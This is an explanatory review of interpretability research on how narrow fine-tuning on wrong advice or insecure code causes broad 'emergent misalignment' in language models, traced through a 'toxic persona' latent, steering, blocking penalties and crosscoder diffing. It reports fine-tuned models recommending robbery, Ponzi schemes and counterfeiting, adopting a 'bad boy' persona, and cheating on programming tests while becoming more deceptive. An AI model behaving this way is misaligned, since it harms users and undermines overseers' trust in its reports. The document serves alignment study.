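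Some critics accept that networks have similar representations but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a state occurs with either of two things, correlation can't settle whether it represents one, the other or "either". Two networks could therefore be similar because they follow the same misleading regularity, for example if both group Waterbirds pictures by background.

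Similarity scores also don't identify individual features. Rotating all of a network's activation vectors leaves every distance and inner product unchanged, but it can change what every unit responds to, so two networks could have a perfect similarity score even if no unit in one responds to the same thing as a unit in the other.

This matters less for transfer, because a linear map can undo a rotation. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and others, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single trained linear layer and got good results on captioning images and answering questions about them. The language model had learned from text, but it could use the vision model's features after the linear layer transformed them.

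## Bad advice and the toxic persona feature: how narrow fine-tuning has broad effects

A language model can also carry over something that nobody wanted it to learn. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. On questions that had nothing to do with code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. ("Misaligned" describes a model whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend.)

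How often broad misalignment appears depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on a set of 48. As a control, Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

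### Wrong advice in one domain

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the effect is not specific to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one domain, then tested it with 44 prompts on other topics. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

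Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because obviously wrong advice also led to more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted similarly, so the fine-tuning was not simply undoing that training. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. They gave it no wrong answers to copy, only higher scores when its own answers were wrong, and it still became misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they took this result as a sign that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents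 it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle-layer activations, using pre-training text, then applied it to both versions of the model. They narrowed the SAE's list of latents in two stages.

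| Stage | Latents left | What the stage tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 2.1 million | Whether the latents help to reconstruct activations |
| Ranking by increased activation on the 44 prompts | 1,000 | Whether fine-tuning on wrong answers makes them more active |
| Steering | 10 | Whether they change how often the model gives misaligned answers |

The ranking averaged the increase over nine models, one fine-tuned on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. In the steering stage, the researchers added each candidate's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They then adjusted the steering strength for the most promising candidates so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

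None of the nine latents whose activation increased most were among the final ten chosen in the steering stage. The latent with the strongest effect on behaviour ranked tenth by activation increase, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

### What the toxic persona latent does

In pre-training text, that strongest latent responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues therefore called it the "toxic persona" latent.

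Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the latent's direction produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, these effects are separate evidence for the label.

Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, such as sarcastic bad advice or sarcastic lines in fiction. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, whereas a latent for satire did reduce its accuracy. No single latent produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models, so several related latents acting together explain the results better than one latent alone.

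The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. The latent was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent wrong answers for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. That model's misalignment score was zero on the 44 prompts, but it was more deceptive in other tests than a model fine-tuned on honest solutions.

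Reversing the effect took fewer than 200 benign examples. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on secure code, in batches of four. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mainly suppressed the broad misalignment and left more of the narrow behaviour in place.

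The researchers describe this as a fairly easy case because they already knew which behaviour to look for, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100. The steering stage, however, needed prompts that reveal the behaviour.

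### Four more models

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers to eight unrelated questions were then misaligned. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on good advice in the same domain. Changes caused by the subject matter would occur in both copies, so subtracting one from the other cancels them out.

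Only 7 to 27 per cent of the SAE latents changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while latents for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the 200 latents with the largest changes in each direction had no obvious connection with alignment.

The researchers read the labels, chose about 30 candidate latents per model and steered with them. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. The most effective was a Gemma 3 latent for harmful jailbreak characters. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, well above the highest rate from fine-tuning.

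To check whether steering with any changed latent would do the same, Vetter and colleagues also tried 50 random latents from the most-changed group in each of three models. At the best strength for each latent, the random ones produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen ones. The labels therefore helped to find latents that affect behaviour. The size of the change did not help, since it did not correlate with the effect of steering. Some of the latents that were best at causing misalignment failed to suppress it across all three domains.

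The same study looked for the origin of these latents in a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pre-training data. The documents that activated them most were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning did cause it when a language model had first turned the same material into questions and answers. So training a model on text that activates a persona latent is not always enough to make it adopt the persona. The question-and-answer format may explain the difference, since it trains the model to give the villain's words as its own reply, but the language model's wording could also be responsible.

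### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas during pre-training, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad persona makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens it. The persona then affects the model's answers on other subjects too.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model's tendency to give a wrong answer is 2p + c on questions about cars and 2p + m on questions about medicine, where p is the strength of a general "bad adviser" feature, and c and m are specific to each subject. All three start at zero, and fine-tuning on bad advice about cars raises 2p + c to 5. Gradient descent changes p and c in proportion to their weights, 2 and 1, so it stops at p = 2 and c = 1. The tendency to give wrong medical answers rises from 0 to 4, although the training data contained no medical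 questions. If p were fixed at zero, c would rise to 5 and the medical answers would not change.

### Blocking the latents during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to hold down the equivalent of p in a real model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning on wrong financial advice, and used steering to select 20 latents that controlled misalignment. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss,

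λ Σ ReLU(z − z₀)²,

averaged over the tokens of the answers. Here z is a latent's strength in the model during training, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If a latent has strength 0.2 in the original and rises to 0.5, it adds 0.09λ to the loss. If it falls to 0.1, it adds nothing. (For latents that become weaker in misaligned models, the sign is reversed.)

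This was unusually hard because the model still had to learn to give wrong financial advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40 per cent of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers above the blocked one worked better, cutting misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent with little extra incoherence.

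Penalising the latents selected with financial advice also reduced misalignment in six other domains. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent, while the wrong advice the models were supposed to learn became only 4 per cent less frequent. Penalising random latents, or those whose activation had changed most, reduced misalignment much less or not at all. This suggests that, for a short period of training, a model can learn to give wrong advice in one domain without becoming broadly misaligned.

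With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers were not needed to get around the block. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The cause was therefore already in that layer, probably along directions that the 20 latents did not cover. They searched again and found more latents that could steer the model towards misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the rate lower. In terms of the calculation above, the model seems to have had general features other than p, which training used once p was unavailable.

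### Is a persona the cause?

All these latents came from comparing a model with a misaligned copy. Nadaf instead looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5 14B before anyone had fine-tuned it to misbehave. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer didn't change, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main differences lay in similar directions across many answers and four domains. Nadaf then added or removed those directions and compared the effects with those of random directions.

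| Intervention | Effect of persona directions on misalignment | Effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them throughout fine-tuning | Falls from 27.7% to 0% | Almost none (27.5%) |
| Remove them from the fine-tuned model as it answers | Falls by about a third | None |
| Add them to the original model | Rises to as much as 45.4% | None |

Nadaf concludes that the directions are necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. The evidence for sufficiency is good, but the evidence for necessity is weaker. Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data, and its score on the measure for that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. A model may be unable to learn from a reckless speaker if it cannot represent one. The blocking experiment is better evidence for necessity, because the model still learned the narrow task.

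The result also depends on how the intervention works. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model's activations away from the persona direction during fine-tuning. This raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, which they attributed to the optimiser compensating for the push.

Even if the directions cause misalignment, they need not represent a character. Nadaf describes two accounts. In the inference account, the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is speaking and applies its conclusion everywhere. In the accumulation account, misalignment spreads because some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. The calculation with p fits both accounts, since p could encode a speaker's character or just a property that many bad answers share.

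The control with educational code should help decide between the two explanations, because it changes the implied intention but keeps the code the same. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code moved Qwen towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. This favours inference, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the movement common to both. A step on ordinary harmless chat also pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. After full training, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those fine-tuned on educational code did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o, so the evidence from Qwen that implied intention matters is weak.

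Vetter and colleagues mention a third account, based on superposition. If the directions of two features overlap, training that strengthens one can also strengthen the other. Fine-tuning on data whose features lie close to toxic ones would then cause misalignment, whatever the data implied about the speaker. Steering can't rule this out, because it shows what a direction does once it is active, not why fine-tuning strengthened it. So although there is strong evidence that a few directions control much of the misbehaviour, the explanation that the model has inferred a bad character remains a plausible hypothesis.

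### New features or new uses of old ones?

In these experiments, fine-tuning seems to strengthen features that the model already had, but the methods make this result more likely. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE only on pre-training text because they assumed that the important representations form during pre-training. If fine-tuning had created a new feature, the SAE would have had no latent for it.

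If fine-tuning created a new feature, an SAE trained only on pre-training text could register it as an increase in old latents. Suppose the new feature's direction has length 1 and an inner product of 0.6 with the toxic persona direction. When the new feature is active at strength 1, the projection onto the old direction rises by 0.6, and the rest goes to other latents or to the reconstruction error. Such an SAE is therefore biased towards finding old features.

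The steering results partly address this objection. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, so its later layers could already turn that direction into bad behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore did not need to create new features, although it may still have created some.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one list of latents from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after training as a chat assistant. For each position in a text, a shared encoder takes the activation vectors of both models and gives each latent j a single strength, fⱼ. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation vector:

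x̂(base) = b(base) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

x̂(chat) = b(chat) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

A latent therefore has one pattern of activity but two directions, one in each model. If the base model has no use for a latent, the latent's direction in that model should shrink to zero length. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it as

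R = ‖d(chat)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. A value near 0 means that only the base model uses the latent, ½ means that both use it equally, and 1 means that only the chat model does. (The formula in Minder and colleagues is slightly different but has the same values at these three points.) Early research found latents with R close to 1 and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced the corresponding concepts.

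### False "new" latents

Minder and colleagues showed that many of those latents could be artefacts of the L1 penalty, which in a crosscoder is λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖). This penalty can make a feature that was already in the base model look new in the chat model in two ways.

Complete shrinkage is one way a feature that both models share can look new in the chat model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, with λ = 0.5 and fⱼ fixed at 1. For the base model, training minimises (0.25 − a)² + 0.5a, which gives a length a of zero. For the chat model, the best length is 0.75. R is then 1, as if the feature were new, although the true strengths would give 0.8.

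The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models encode a feature at strength 1 along the same direction. A single shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two latents that are active on the same texts, one used only by the base model and the other only by the chat model, have a total penalty of λ + λ, also 2λ. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces two latents, the chat-only one will look like a new feature even though the base model also has it.

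BatchTopK, a version of the TopK rule that counts active latents across a whole batch of inputs, largely avoids both errors. It doesn't penalize length, so short directions aren't pushed to zero. It also limits the total number of active latents, and two separate latents count as two towards that limit, while a shared one counts as one.

Minder and colleagues checked individual latents that were supposedly new by measuring how much of each one's chat direction was needed to explain the activations in each model. They then divided the base model's figure by the chat model's. This ratio is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.25, so the feature is also in the base model. Most of the 3,176 latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model in the crosscoder with an L1 penalty failed a stricter version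 of this check. Most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several reasons for refusing a request.

The researchers also tested whether such latents affect behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared its predictions with those of the normal chat model. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that seemed most specific to the chat model. Near the start of a reply, adding the half with the highest R closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two sets of predictions, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking the latents by R did not pick out the more important half.

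Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active when a story character refuses something, and chat training makes it active on harmful requests too. On those requests, the direction is active only in the chat model, so a crosscoder may list it as new.

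### Corrections from 2026

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain that training favours shared latents because they help reconstruct both models. They reserved some latents for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety checks, where missing a difference is worse than a false alarm. For the reserved latents, R is no longer evidence, because the design sets it to 0 or 1.

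Narrow fine-tuning may change a model too little for a standard crosscoder to represent the difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a loss term that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. They tested ten fine-tuned models, including several with emergent misalignment, and found a latent that affected the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. When they compared two identical copies of a model, every latent outside the shared group had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences.

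In the misaligned models, one of the latents with the highest R also caused misalignment when Kassem and colleagues used it to steer the original model. A high R therefore does not prove that a model acquired a new ability. *Reviving Your MNEME*, an earlier study by Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), classifies each latent as amplified, suppressed or unchanged by fine-tuning, rather than as old or new.

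R also compares only the lengths of the two directions, not where they point. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two separately trained models and found many latents that counted as shared although their two directions were almost perpendicular. This can happen because separately trained models can encode the same feature along unrelated directions. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original model's weights, so a large angle between their two directions would be better evidence that the feature had changed.

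### Entity tracking and reasoning

Other studies of how models compute their answers also mostly found reuse. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that mainly the same circuit performs the task before and after fine-tuning, by following the position of the correct entity. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit in the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole original model. Most of the improvement came from handling positional information better.

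Training a model to reason at length is a larger change. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with a reasoning model made from it. They replaced the reasoning model's small two-layer networks with the base model's, then trained a transcoder beside each one to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. Each transcoder latent therefore describes part of the change.

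A language model sorted the latents by the texts that activate them. About 48 per cent concerned ordinary language, 37 per cent technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only about 9 per cent reasoning itself, such as when the model rechecks an assumption. The reasoning latents mainly affected answer length, while the others had more effect on accuracy relative to their effect on length.

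Hu and colleagues then traced the model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Some of these promote words of hesitation, and the rest respond to the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, from 26 to 20 per cent.

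In one example, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The hesitation latents drew mainly on representations from the base model, and the researchers found no new latents for checking or doubting the answer. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to hesitate in response to something it already represented. However, the base model's layers may do some checking, and the method does not analyse how fine-tuning changed the attention layers. An adapter latent also shows only where the computation changed, not whether the base model already encoded the property that activates it or fine-tuning created that property. To find out, researchers would have to look for the property in the base model.
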